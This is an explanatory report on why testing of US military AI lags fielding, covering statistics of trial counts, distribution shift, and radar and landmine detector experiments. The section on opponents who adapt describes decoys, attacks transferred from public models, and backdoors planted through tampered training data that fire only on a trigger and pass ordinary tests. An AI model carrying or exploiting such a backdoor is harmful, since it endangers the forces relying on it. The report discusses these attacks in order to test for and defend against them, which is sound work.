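# Military AI and the test and evaluation gap: why testing lags behind fielding, how service members come to trust AI, and how deployment could proceed in stages

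## How are military systems tested before they are used?

Armed forces test and evaluate weapons, vehicles and software to find out what they do before soldiers depend on them. Testing gathers data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation judges that data against stated criteria. Armed forces built their methods and test offices around equipment that changed slowly. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets, steer drones and aircraft, and advise commanders. Developers can change these AI systems within days. The test and evaluation gap is the difference between what the systems already do in service and what testing has shown about them. Most of the public record on this gap is American, because the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) publishes much of its test policy.

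The US Navy's search for sea mines shows how the gap between testing and fielding can open. Underwater drones scan the seabed with sonar, and a model (a program that learned its task from examples) sorts what they find. According to gCaptain, a maritime news site, the model has to tell fish traps from explosives, and sailors review the images before the Navy clears a shipping zone. Updating the model used to take six months. At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, cut that to a few days, a 97 per cent reduction according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Verdict reported that five companies had supplied parts of the software. One of them, Domino Data Lab, has since won a contract worth up to $100 million. According to Reuters' *US Navy turns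 to AI firm Domino* (2026), its software can be used to train the drones to recognise new types of mine in days, which the Navy wants for the Strait of Hormuz.

Developers retrain models because the data a model meets in use may differ from the data used to train or test it, a difference engineers call distribution shift. A detector that learned from mines on sand, for example, may do badly over rock or against a mine of a new shape. Such a shift takes the model outside its operating envelope, the stated set of tasks, places, conditions and opponents for which testers have shown the system to work. Retraining on fresh data can extend the envelope, but it also produces a different model. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, concluded that each retrained version must be evaluated before it goes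 back into service, for as long as the model remains in use.

If the Navy updates a model every six months, testers face two new versions a year. Cutting that interval by 97 per cent would bring it down to five or six days, or more than sixty versions a year if the Navy retrained without pause, which it presumably won't. But faster retraining does not by itself speed up trials at sea, and test results from one version carry over to the next only if someone can explain why they should.

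### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and building the system. Contractors and government testers run it to find faults and to check that the system meets its specifications. They could test the mine detector by running its model on recorded sonar images whose contents they already know. Suppose the images contain 100 mines and the model flags 120 objects, of which 90 are mines. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent. Its recall, the share of the mines that it finds, is 90 per cent. In use, a crew would lose time checking false alarms like the 30 here, and a missed mine like the other ten could sink a ship.

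Operational testing checks whether the system works in combat. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the US Department of Defense's policy on such testing, requires typical military users, realistic combat conditions and a system representative of the one units will receive. For the mine detector, an ordinary crew would have to clear a channel of dummy mines in a real current.

Operational testers evaluate almost every system for effectiveness, suitability, and survivability. The instruction defines effectiveness as the degree to which the unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, so a detector with excellent recall still fails if its alerts reach the bridge too late. Suitability is whether troops can keep the system working in the field, which depends on reliability, maintenance, safety, training, and a usable interface. Survivability is whether the system and its users can withstand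 an attack and resume the mission. Attacks include missiles and cyberattacks, and for AI the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds attacks on the model itself, such as corrupting its data or feeding it deceptive inputs. Weapons must also be lethal, meaning able to destroy their targets. Testers study survivability and lethality partly through live-fire tests on systems configured for combat.

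Many systems do poorly. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office, or DOT&E) oversees this work, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives its verdicts for the year to September 2025:

| Question | Systems that passed in fiscal 2025 | Share that passed in the nine years before |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 | 53% |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 | 48% |
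| Survivable | 6 of 12 | 30% |

A dozen systems is too few to establish a trend, and some of those that failed received a partial pass. The reasons for failure are more informative than the rates. Programmes fell short on suitability because of unreliable hardware and software, safety problems and poor training, which a bench test can easily miss. The office also graded the tests themselves and judged only 16 of 26 fully adequate, in part because the system tested did not represent the one in the field. This mismatch could become routine for a model that changes every week.

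### Who tests, and who decides

A programme office is the team that buys a particular system and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. It works with the contractor and arranges much of the developmental testing. Each military department also has an independent operational test agency, which plans and runs the operational tests. The agency reports directly to the head of its service, not to the people buying the system.

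The operational test office oversees these agencies. It approves test plans for major programmes, judges whether the testing was adequate, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In September 2025 it had 173 systems on its oversight list, a few months after the Secretary ordered cuts to its staff. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing.

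The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the adoption of AI across the department and issues guidance on how to test it. The office used to report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official. In August 2025 the department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to the same report. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 173 systems on the oversight list, because one system can contain several uses. But the list favours expensive, prominent or militarily critical programmes, so many smaller AI tools probably never reach the operational test office. Their testing would depend on the service or programme that wants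 them.

None of these testers decides whether to field a system. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, separate that decision from both testing and evaluation. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, makes it by weighing the testers' judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule. A system can therefore enter service despite a bad test report. This can be reasonable. If mines have closed a strait, a detector that finds most of them may be much better than none, provided the commander knows that it misses some. Public statements about military AI often show only that a system was fielded, not that it passed its tests.

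### Four kinds of military AI

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI programs that follow human-written rules as "just software", for which ordinary software testing is enough. Models that learn from data are harder to test because they may have millions or billions of internal values that no engineer can read as instructions. The difficulty depends on what the system produces, because that determines what a tester can check.

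Perception models, such as the mine detector, produce labels. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, also started with this kind of model, which detects and identifies objects in images and video. Each image has a right answer, so testers can score the model, and test methods are most mature for models of this kind. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers hold back an independent data set that developers never see, so that nobody can tune the model to the test. The set should include examples unlike the training data, to show how well the model performs under distribution shift.

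Testers have to judge autonomous vehicles and weapons over whole missions, because there may be no single right turn for a drone to make, and each turn changes what it sees next. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) traces the main difficulty to the absence of a human operator in continuous control, which shifts responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester. Simulation helps only to a point. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA built a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in a simulator, then installed it in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard who could switch it off. According to Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the novel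 manoeuvres that had excited the developers were often the ones that made pilots shut the program down. A tester would still need to know whether those manoeuvres were dangerous or merely strange.

Decision-support systems give advice in the form of targets, plans or assessments that a person accepts or rejects. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used the language model Claude through the Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Maven therefore now includes a language model as well as image recognition, and good scores on images don't show whether the advice is good. Testing the advice alone is also not enough, because the outcome depends on what the officer does with it. A mediocre system used by an alert officer could do less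 harm than a very good one whose rare errors the officer misses.

Agentic systems pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels at which such a system needs testing: the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and control software) and the deployed system, in which several agents work with human staff. Each level introduces behavior that was absent at the level below. A model may answer every test question well, yet an agent built on it can consult the wrong database in its second step and then reason correctly from the wrong data. An agent that remembers past sessions may also behave differently a week later, even if no one has updated it.

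### Trust, trustworthiness and the assurance case

A system is trustworthy if it does what its users need within its operating envelope and fails in ways they can handle. Trust is a user's attitude towards the system, and people can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. Testers want calibrated reliance, where users accept the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

The National Academies credit military aircrews' confidence in their aircraft to extensive testing, user feedback and long operational use, which taught crews how the equipment could fail and what to do about it. AI weakens this basis for confidence when a new version arrives before crews have learned how the old one behaves. According to GAO, the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI aims both to make systems trustworthy and to speed adoption by overcoming hesitancy. These aims are compatible when there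 is good evidence that a system is trustworthy, but when the evidence is thin, efforts to reduce hesitancy may remove doubts that users were right to have.

An assurance case sets out claims about a system's trustworthiness, the evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. A claim about the mine detector might be that it finds at least 90 per cent of a certain type of mine, on sand, at depths of 10 to 50 metres. The evidence would be trial results. The argument would give reasons to believe that the trial seabed resembles the one in the strait, and that results from the tested version hold for the version now on the drones. For agentic systems, Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part, because testers can complete every required test and still lack grounds to infer how the system will behave in the field.

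### Three separate lags

The test and evaluation gap is more accurately described as three lags than simply as slow testing, because progress on one may not help with the others.

Test methods lag behind the technology. The 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in input. The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing excludes generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The guidebook on autonomous systems leaves out decision aids that do not physically act. A language model that advises a headquarters therefore falls outside both the manual and the autonomous systems guidebook, although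 the general duty to test still applies to it and the Chief Digital and AI Office can issue its own guidance.

The institutions that test and oversee military AI have not kept up with how fast it changes. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, said in 2025 that the services used to upgrade software in blocks every couple of years, with time for several stages of testing, whereas AI updates may come within hours or days. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that test policy for the two purchasing routes that take most weapons spending largely omitted practices common at leading companies, such as testing in repeated cycles and asking users for feedback throughout. The office overseeing responsible military AI was also understaffed, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep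 pace with department's ambitions*, 2026).

Evidence about human-machine teams is probably the least developed. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems calls the available measures of such teams "not yet comprehensive or mature". DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only means of judging usability, workload and frustration. Surveys cannot show whether a sailor who reports confidence in the mine detector would have caught a mine that it missed. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices but did not assess human supervision of agentic systems, partly because that requires experiments with people and partly because testers must know how consistently a system performs before they can judge how much an operator should rely on it.

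## How many trials does it take to know an AI system's error rate?

How far an operator should rely on a system depends partly on how often it fails. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so testers run a limited number of trials and infer it from the number of failures. For the mine detector, a trial could be one dummy mine on the seabed, and a failure would be a missed mine. Suppose the detector finds all 20 mines in 20 trials. A detector that misses one mine in ten would do equally well about 12 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but does not rule out a rather bad detector.

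### The zero-failure formula

Testers can calculate how long a clean run must be before luck becomes an implausible explanation for it. If the detector misses each mine with probability p, it finds each one with probability 1 − p. If the trials are also independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in another, it finds n mines in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For the customary 95 per cent confidence, testers choose n so that a detector with an unacceptable p would produce a clean run at most 5 per cent of the time:

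(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 1 per cent, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995. Dividing 3 by the miss rate gives approximately the same number.

If a test allows one failure, testers add the probability of exactly one failure, n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), to the left-hand side and keep the same 5 per cent limit. For a miss rate of 1 per cent, the required number of trials rises to 473.

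| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Trials with no failures | Trials with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The longer test is worth considering because it is less likely to fail a good system by chance. A detector that misses one mine in 1,000, ten times better than a 1 per cent requirement, has about a 26 per cent chance of missing at least one mine in 299 trials and so failing the shorter test. With 473 trials and one permitted miss, its chance of failing drops to 8 per cent. But testers have to choose between the two tests in advance. If they plan 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, they give the detector a second chance to pass, which lowers their confidence in the result to about 92 per cent.

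The 95 per cent confidence figure means that a detector with a 1 per cent miss rate would pass the test only one time in twenty. It is easy to mistake this for a 95 per cent chance that a detector that passed is good, but that chance also depends on how common good detectors were before testing.

A test with no failures is weak evidence about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from AI models. It compares a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts with one that fails once in 2,000. Over 520 attempts, the worse model would show no failures 59 per cent of the time and the better one 77 per cent, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart. However, 520 attempts without a failure are more than enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent.

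### Eight conditions and a monthly update

A single miss rate is of little use if the detector works on sand but fails on rock. Suppose testers care about sand and rock, calm and rough water, and bare and weed-covered mines. That makes eight combinations of conditions. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent in every combination takes 299 trials without a miss in each, or 2,392 in total.

Spreading 299 trials across all eight conditions would require far less testing, but it would show only that the average miss rate is below 1 per cent for that particular mix of conditions. Each condition would get about 37 trials, and 37 trials without a miss on overgrown mines among rocks in rough water would still be consistent with a miss rate of nearly 8 per cent there.

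Running the full 2,392 trials creates a different problem, because almost no detector would pass. One with a miss rate of 0.1 per cent in every condition would have only a 9 per cent chance of completing all eight tests without a miss. Allowing one miss per condition raises the chance of passing to about half but requires 3,784 trials in total.

Suppose the developer replaces the model every 30 days, which is also the Pentagon's target for fielding new commercial models after their release. To complete 2,392 trials in that time, crews would have to lay, scan and recover about 80 dummy mines a day, and they would finish only on the day the model was replaced. Finishing in the first week would take more than 340 trials a day. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires testing to keep pace with the model's development, but most programmes seem unable to run live trials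 on this scale.

A computer could run the model on 2,392 recorded sonar images in minutes, so the number of trials is not always the obstacle. But recorded images test only the model, without the drone, the crew or the current, and only on seabeds that someone has already scanned. They also become a less reliable test when reused. If developers see each month's score and adjust the next version accordingly, they gradually fit the model to the hidden test images, even if they never look at them.

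### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes independent trials, and many cheap ways of collecting trials break that assumption. Suppose testers lay 300 mines in ten fields of 30, and the conditions in each field are so uniform that the detector either finds all of its mines or misses all of them. The test then contains only ten independent trials, and ten trials without a miss rule out only miss rates above 26 per cent. Real fields would fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and testers often won't know where. The same problem arises with consecutive frames of one drone video, and it is severe for agentic systems because each step depends on the ones before it.

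Statisticians do not have to assume that test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) presents a method that allows for dependent results and for the assessor's doubts about independence. The method supports only the most pessimistic reliability claim that fits the evidence, which is a sensible default for a weapon, but it does not reduce the number of trials needed.

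The sample also has to represent the conditions of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. In Germany, with about three dogs to every four cats, the true figure is 90.7 per cent. Using more pictures in the same proportions would narrow each tester's margin of error without correcting the estimate.

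Both could correct their results by reweighting them, because counts of Germany's pets exist. In a war, the opponent chooses how many mines lie among rocks, and has every reason to choose whatever the detector handles worst. Some conditions will be missing altogether. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of their Air Force study, treats it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. Trials under the old conditions, however many, can't establish what the model will do in the new ones.

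### Why laboratory accuracy misleads

Even when the detector behaves exactly as it did in the laboratory, its alarms can be much less reliable in use. Besides recall, which is also called sensitivity, this depends on specificity, the share of harmless objects that a classifier correctly leaves alone. Take a classifier with 95 per cent for both, and let it examine 2,000 objects:

| Share of objects that are mines | Mines flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Precision |
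|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 950 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 95% |
| 5% | 95 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 50% |
| 1% | 19 of 20 | 99 of 1,980 | 16% |

Its accuracy, the share of all objects that it labels correctly, is 95 per cent in every row. Its precision falls from 95 per cent to 50 per cent when mines make up 5 per cent of the objects instead of half, because there are more harmless objects to mistake for mines. A laboratory set with equal numbers of mines and harmless objects is convenient for training and comparing models, but most seabeds contain far more rocks than mines. If a system that proposes targets for attack had a precision of 50 per cent, half of its proposals would be wrong.

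A model can be almost perfectly accurate and still be useless. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. It is right 99.99999 per cent of the time but never warns of an attack.

A zero-failure test can also reward the wrong behaviour, since a detector that flags every object on the seabed will never miss a mine. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, show this trade-off between misses and false alarms with software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkout tills. They simulated 600 customers aged 12 to 17 and set the cut-off age just high enough to catch every one. One teenager whose age the software badly overestimated helped to push the cut-off to almost 27, and the software then stopped about 29 per cent of customers aged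 18 to 50. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also warn that choosing the cut-off after seeing the results can make a system look more reliable than it is. Testers of the mine detector therefore have to fix the alarm threshold before the test and report false alarms as well as misses.

### Ways to need fewer live trials

Military testers have long had methods for learning more from each trial. Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019), in *How Much Testing is Enough?*, reviewed 25 years of American work on the question. They found substantial progress in the use of statistics, simulation and pooled data, but minimal progress on AI and autonomous systems. Each method reduces the number of trials needed by making assumptions about the system, and those assumptions may not hold for a learned model.

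In a designed experiment, testers vary several factors at once according to a plan and fit a statistical model to the results. Suppose they lay 37 mines in each of the eight conditions. They can use all 296 mines to compare sand with rock, with 148 mines on each, and use the same 296 to compare calm water with rough and bare mines with overgrown ones. The approach works best when testers record a measurement, such as the distance at which the detector first recognises a mine, because it distinguishes a narrow success from a comfortable one.

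The saving depends on results between the tested points being similar to results at those points. If the detector works at depths of 20 and 40 metres, testers assume it also works at 30. The guidebook warns that learned models may not respond this smoothly, so designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable the models are. It suggests using designed experiments to measure average performance and searching separately for the worst cases.

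Combinatorial testing is another way to reduce the number of trials. Ten factors with two settings each produce 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen trials, called a covering array, can include every pair of settings at least once. Testers who use these arrays assume that failures come from a few factors acting together. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends them for image detectors, which may be sensitive to odd combinations such as a vehicle's type, its colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. It also notes that an array covering every pair can miss a fault that needs three factors.

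Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial tests ignore how often each situation occurs, so their results cannot give a valid error rate. This is right, but the tests are still useful for finding weaknesses. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used coverage of combinations to pick sets of handwritten digits that put a model under stress. Six trials could reveal a weakness, but they are far too few to measure how often it matters.

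Simulation can supply thousands of trials that would be too dangerous or expensive to run live. Testers can also let a program search the simulator for failures, using each result to choose the next trial. A targeted search can require far fewer trials. Kaur calculates that one attempt with a procedure that makes 90 per cent of bad systems fail, but only 10 per cent of good ones, provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts do about a failure rate of one in 1,000. But the search shows whether someone can make the system fail, and a commander may also need to know how often it will fail when no one is trying to make it fail.

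All of this requires a simulator that reproduces the features of reality that matter to the model, which may differ from those that matter to a person. An artificial sonar image could look perfect to a sailor yet lack a faint texture that the detector relies on. Testers validate a simulator by comparing it with live trials, but those trials usually cover a small part of the conditions of interest. Testers would most like to use a simulator for conditions where they have no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly, but according to the guidebook, existing methods cannot validate one there.

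### Reusing earlier results

Bayesian methods let testers use evidence from earlier tests. Testers start with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is before the new trials, and update it with the new results. The prior can draw on earlier versions of the system, and Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, adds simulations and expert opinion as possible sources. Botts also points out that many modern systems do not fail during testing, which leaves other methods with little data for estimating the failure rate.

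For example, the US Army required each type of Stryker armoured vehicle to average at least 1,000 miles between failures serious enough to end a mission. In operational testing, six command vehicles drove a total of 8,494 miles with one such failure, so the standard estimate was 8,494 miles between failures. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, call this estimate highly suspect. No vehicle had driven 2,000 miles, and developmental testing of much the same vehicle had given an estimate below 2,200 miles. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 1,500 miles to more than 300,000.

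Fronczyk and colleagues therefore combined the developmental and operational results for eight Stryker types. Their model gave each type its own failure rate but treated the rates as related, since the vehicles share a chassis. It also included one common factor for the drop in reliability between developmental and operational testing. The combined analysis produced a more believable figure for the command vehicle and narrower intervals for the types with few failures. It also gave an estimate for the medical evacuation vehicle, which had not failed in operational testing.

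The shared chassis is a physical reason to expect related failure rates, but two versions of a neural network may share their design and most of their training data and still fail on different images. The mathematics does not determine how much weight testers should give to trials of the old version. If the old mine detector found 299 mines out of 299, and testers count each of those trials as half a trial of the new version, they need only about 150 new trials to support the 1 per cent claim. If they count the old trials in full, the new detector passes without any sea trials of its own.

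A statistical model can also assume that a system improves between tests. Fronczyk and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical family of four combat vehicles whose engineers fix faults between three rounds of tests. Their Bayesian model showed all four becoming more reliable, while the standard analysis showed this for only two. But, as they acknowledge, the model assumed that reliability would grow. That assumption is reasonable when a mechanic has replaced a weak brake. Retraining a detector to find a new mine, however, can make it worse at finding an old one, so the same assumption could hide the fault that testers are looking for.

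The choice of prior can greatly change how much testing is needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compared priors for self-driving cars and found that, when the cars had caused 43 deaths, a deliberately cautious prior required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) returned to the Stryker data with several Bayesian methods and measured how much each assumption affected the result. They still consider the approach promising if testers can justify their assumptions. For a retrained model, testers would need at least some evidence that earlier versions had kept their old abilities after similar changes.

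### Have weapons not always relied on small samples?

Armed forces have never fired 2,995 missiles to approve one, so it is fair to ask why AI should face a stricter standard. Some vehicle programmes test extensively. The plan for the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, the Humvee's replacement, required 160,000 miles of reliability driving, according to Fronczyk, Dickinson and colleagues (2015). But testing on that scale is unusual for expensive munitions. *Bayesian Data Analysis in R* (Fronczyk, 2016) lists space launch vehicles and nuclear warheads among the systems whose reliability analysts estimate with Bayesian methods, and nobody can test either of these thousands of times.

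Small samples work for a missile because the test shots are only part of the evidence. Engineers know how drag changes with speed and how a motor burns in the cold, and they can measure a fin's strength on a bench. A few firings then check the whole calculation. If a missile flies as predicted at two speeds, engineers have a physical reason to expect that it will do so at most speeds in between. They also know that this reasoning is less reliable near the speed of sound, where a missile's behaviour can change sharply, so they can run extra tests there.

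The guidebook makes the same comparison and concludes that, for most uses of machine learning, no theory predicts where the equivalent of the speed of sound lies. An aircraft typically begins to perform poorly at the edge of its operating envelope, but a machine learning system may perform poorly in scattered patches throughout the envelope, between conditions that it handles well. A mine detector might recognise a mine at 20 metres and at 40 but miss it at 31 because of a pattern in the sand that no engineer would have thought to vary.

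The difference between AI-enabled and conventional systems is one of degree. Ordinary software has no equivalent of aerodynamics either, and its faults do not follow the failure patterns of worn parts. Physics also helps in testing some parts of an AI-enabled system. Sonar echoes weaken with distance in a known way, so testers can extrapolate the quality of the image even if they cannot extrapolate how the model will classify it. In some cases, mathematical analysis of a trained model can put a limit on its worst errors without any trials. Where neither method helps, testers can still make a narrower claim. If a detector found all 59 bare mines in a test on sand in calm water, the result would support a miss rate below 5 per cent for that kind of mine on that kind of seabed. A commander could then use the detector there, but not yet in rocky channels.

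## Which assumptions behind established testing fail for AI systems?

A successful test on sand in calm water helps a commander only if the test conditions resemble the channel the ships will use. Testers of conventional weapons can often assume this resemblance because they know what the weapon is supposed to do, it will be the same next month, and its parts work together much as they did on the bench. Some of these assumptions fail for learned models, and more fail for agentic systems.

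### Models that learn from examples

The US Air Force traditionally tests systems against written requirements, first in developmental and then in operational testing, and sends any system that fails back for more work. In 2023 the National Academies concluded that this sequence had served the Air Force well for 70 years but did not work for AI, partly because testers often did not know which requirements to test against.

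Nobody can specify which patterns of pixels make a truck the way an engineer can specify the load a wing must bear. Developers instead give the model examples, from which it learns a rule, so the examples take the place of a specification. The National Academies distinguish sound data, in which every example is valid, from complete data, which cover everything the model may encounter. Testers can check soundness by inspecting the examples, but completeness is much harder to check because they can't inspect what is missing. A model trained without images from freezing weather will not be accurate in the cold, and a test set from the same collection would not reveal this.

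Testing without a full specification can still be useful. Project Maven had no formal performance requirements for its models, so its team tested them on data the vendors had never seen, then agreed with users whether the results were good enough. Around 2019, an updated vision model did worse than the version in service, although every earlier update had improved performance. Users needed the update immediately, and the test itself could have been at fault, but the team held the model back. According to the National Academies, the team then found that the vendor had lost several key data scientists and that their replacements had delivered a poorly tested algorithm. Testing on hidden data can reliably show that one version is worse than another, but it is much less useful for predicting how either will perform somewhere new.

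### How far accuracy falls in new conditions

Recent measurements show that the drop can be very large. Radar can produce images of the ground at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have measured vehicle recognition in such images mainly on a public data set called MSTAR. Modern networks identify its ten military vehicles about 99 per cent of the time. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground around each vehicle looks much the same in the training and test images, so a network can learn the ground instead of the vehicle. Researchers had pointed this out by 2004, but MSTAR remained the standard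 test.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger and more varied data set, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained networks on two of the scenes and tested them on the other three:

| What the network saw | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

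In the new scenes, the network did better without the background, so what it had learned about the ground was hurting its performance. The test was severe, because the two training scenes were simple and the other three were cluttered. A military developer would presumably train on more varied ground. But even the network given only the vehicles lost about two thirds of its accuracy, so removing the background does not solve the problem.

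Scores on the standard test may not reveal the problem either. Shaya repeated the experiment with a network that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images. It matched the first network on whole MSTAR images but did six points better with the vehicle blanked out, which suggests that it relied more on the background. Finding this difference required retraining both networks on altered images, and government testers may have neither the training data nor the means to do this. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many test methods from AI research do not suit defence programmes because one organisation develops the system and another tests it.

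Accuracy also falls when the angle of view changes. Networks that Shaya trained on images from a single downward angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. They averaged 58 per cent when the radar's angle was 15 degrees higher or lower, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Filling only some of the gaps in the training data can reduce accuracy on the vehicle types still missing. When most types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when no type had them. The network mostly mistook them for types that had training images from that angle. An army with complete data on its own vehicles and incomplete data on a new enemy vehicle could face this problem.

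An Air Force targeting model trained on narrow data was right "maybe about 25% of the time", according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*.

In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors to find two types of landmine in photographs taken in Italy, using harmless replicas, and then tested them on photographs from the United States. They scored each detector out of 100 with a measure that penalises both missed mines and false alarms. All 35 scored lower in the United States, but some dropped much further than others. One popular family of detectors fell from an average of 87.5 to 42.9, while the most robust detector fell only from 88.0 to 79.9. A buyer who chose the detector with the best Italian score would not have got the one that performed best in the United States.

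Lekhak and colleagues also found that the labels used to score the detectors were unreliable. The original labels missed some mines, marked others in the wrong place and, in the American photographs, swapped the names of the two types. On the Italian test photographs, the same detections scored 87.5 with the corrected labels and 43.0 with the original ones. Bad labels had therefore lowered the score by about as many points as the move to another country did. Testers who see a sudden drop need to check the labels before they blame the model.

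In 2023 the National Academies found that models could not reliably recognise unfamiliar conditions and warn their users. Conditions can also change gradually, as when dirt builds up on a lens, or invisibly to users, as when a supplier updates the sensor's software. Researchers are now working on separate tools to monitor for such changes. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares three of them on speed as well as accuracy, because a warning is of little use after a drone has finished its search.

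### Opponents who adapt

Unlike bad weather, an enemy will look for a model's weak points. Small changes to a stop sign have caused a model to classify it as a speed limit sign, and an opponent can use camouflage and decoys in the same way without breaking into any computer. An attacker who can tamper with the training data could also plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail only when a trigger appears, such as a painted mark, so the model would still pass every ordinary test. The National Academies consider it impossible to test for every trigger, and suggest that testers simulate a backdoor failure and check whether a separate monitor detects it.

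Many published attacks require full access to the model, and the National Academies thought these unlikely to work against a well-protected military system. But an opponent may be able to develop an attack on a similar public model and then use it on the military one. Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, though this often makes it less accurate and does not protect it against new ones. Good test results against known decoys are therefore weak evidence that a system will handle new ones, especially if the opponent has had time to see which decoys worked.

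### What 240 test practices take for granted

Agentic systems are built on learned models, so they inherit all these problems and add others. Richard and colleagues set out to identify the assumptions behind existing test methods and determine which ones agentic systems break. They extracted 240 practices from 26 public documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly American, British and NATO. They counted an activity as a practice if the document made clear what testers examined, at which stage and against what criterion. For each practice, they asked what it presupposes about the system under test. They kept an assumption only if the description stated or directly implied it, and ended up with eight. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists found through personal contacts.

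This method has two important limits. First, classified programmes may have solved some of the problems, and official documents tend to leave out the informal tricks that experienced testers use. Second, the researchers did not test any agentic system. They inferred how well each assumption holds by comparing how the test methods work with how the systems work. Their review can show that an assumption is unsafe, but not how often it fails or how much harm results. The radar and landmine experiments supply such numbers for perception models, but there seems to be no public equivalent for agentic systems in military headquarters.

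### Bounded behaviour, known inputs and fixed connections

Testers can't try every possible action of a complex system, so they group actions they expect to behave alike and try one or two from each group. This works if the range of behaviour is bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole. But an agentic system generates its actions as it runs, and a tester has to judge the whole sequence of steps, which Richard and colleagues call a trajectory.

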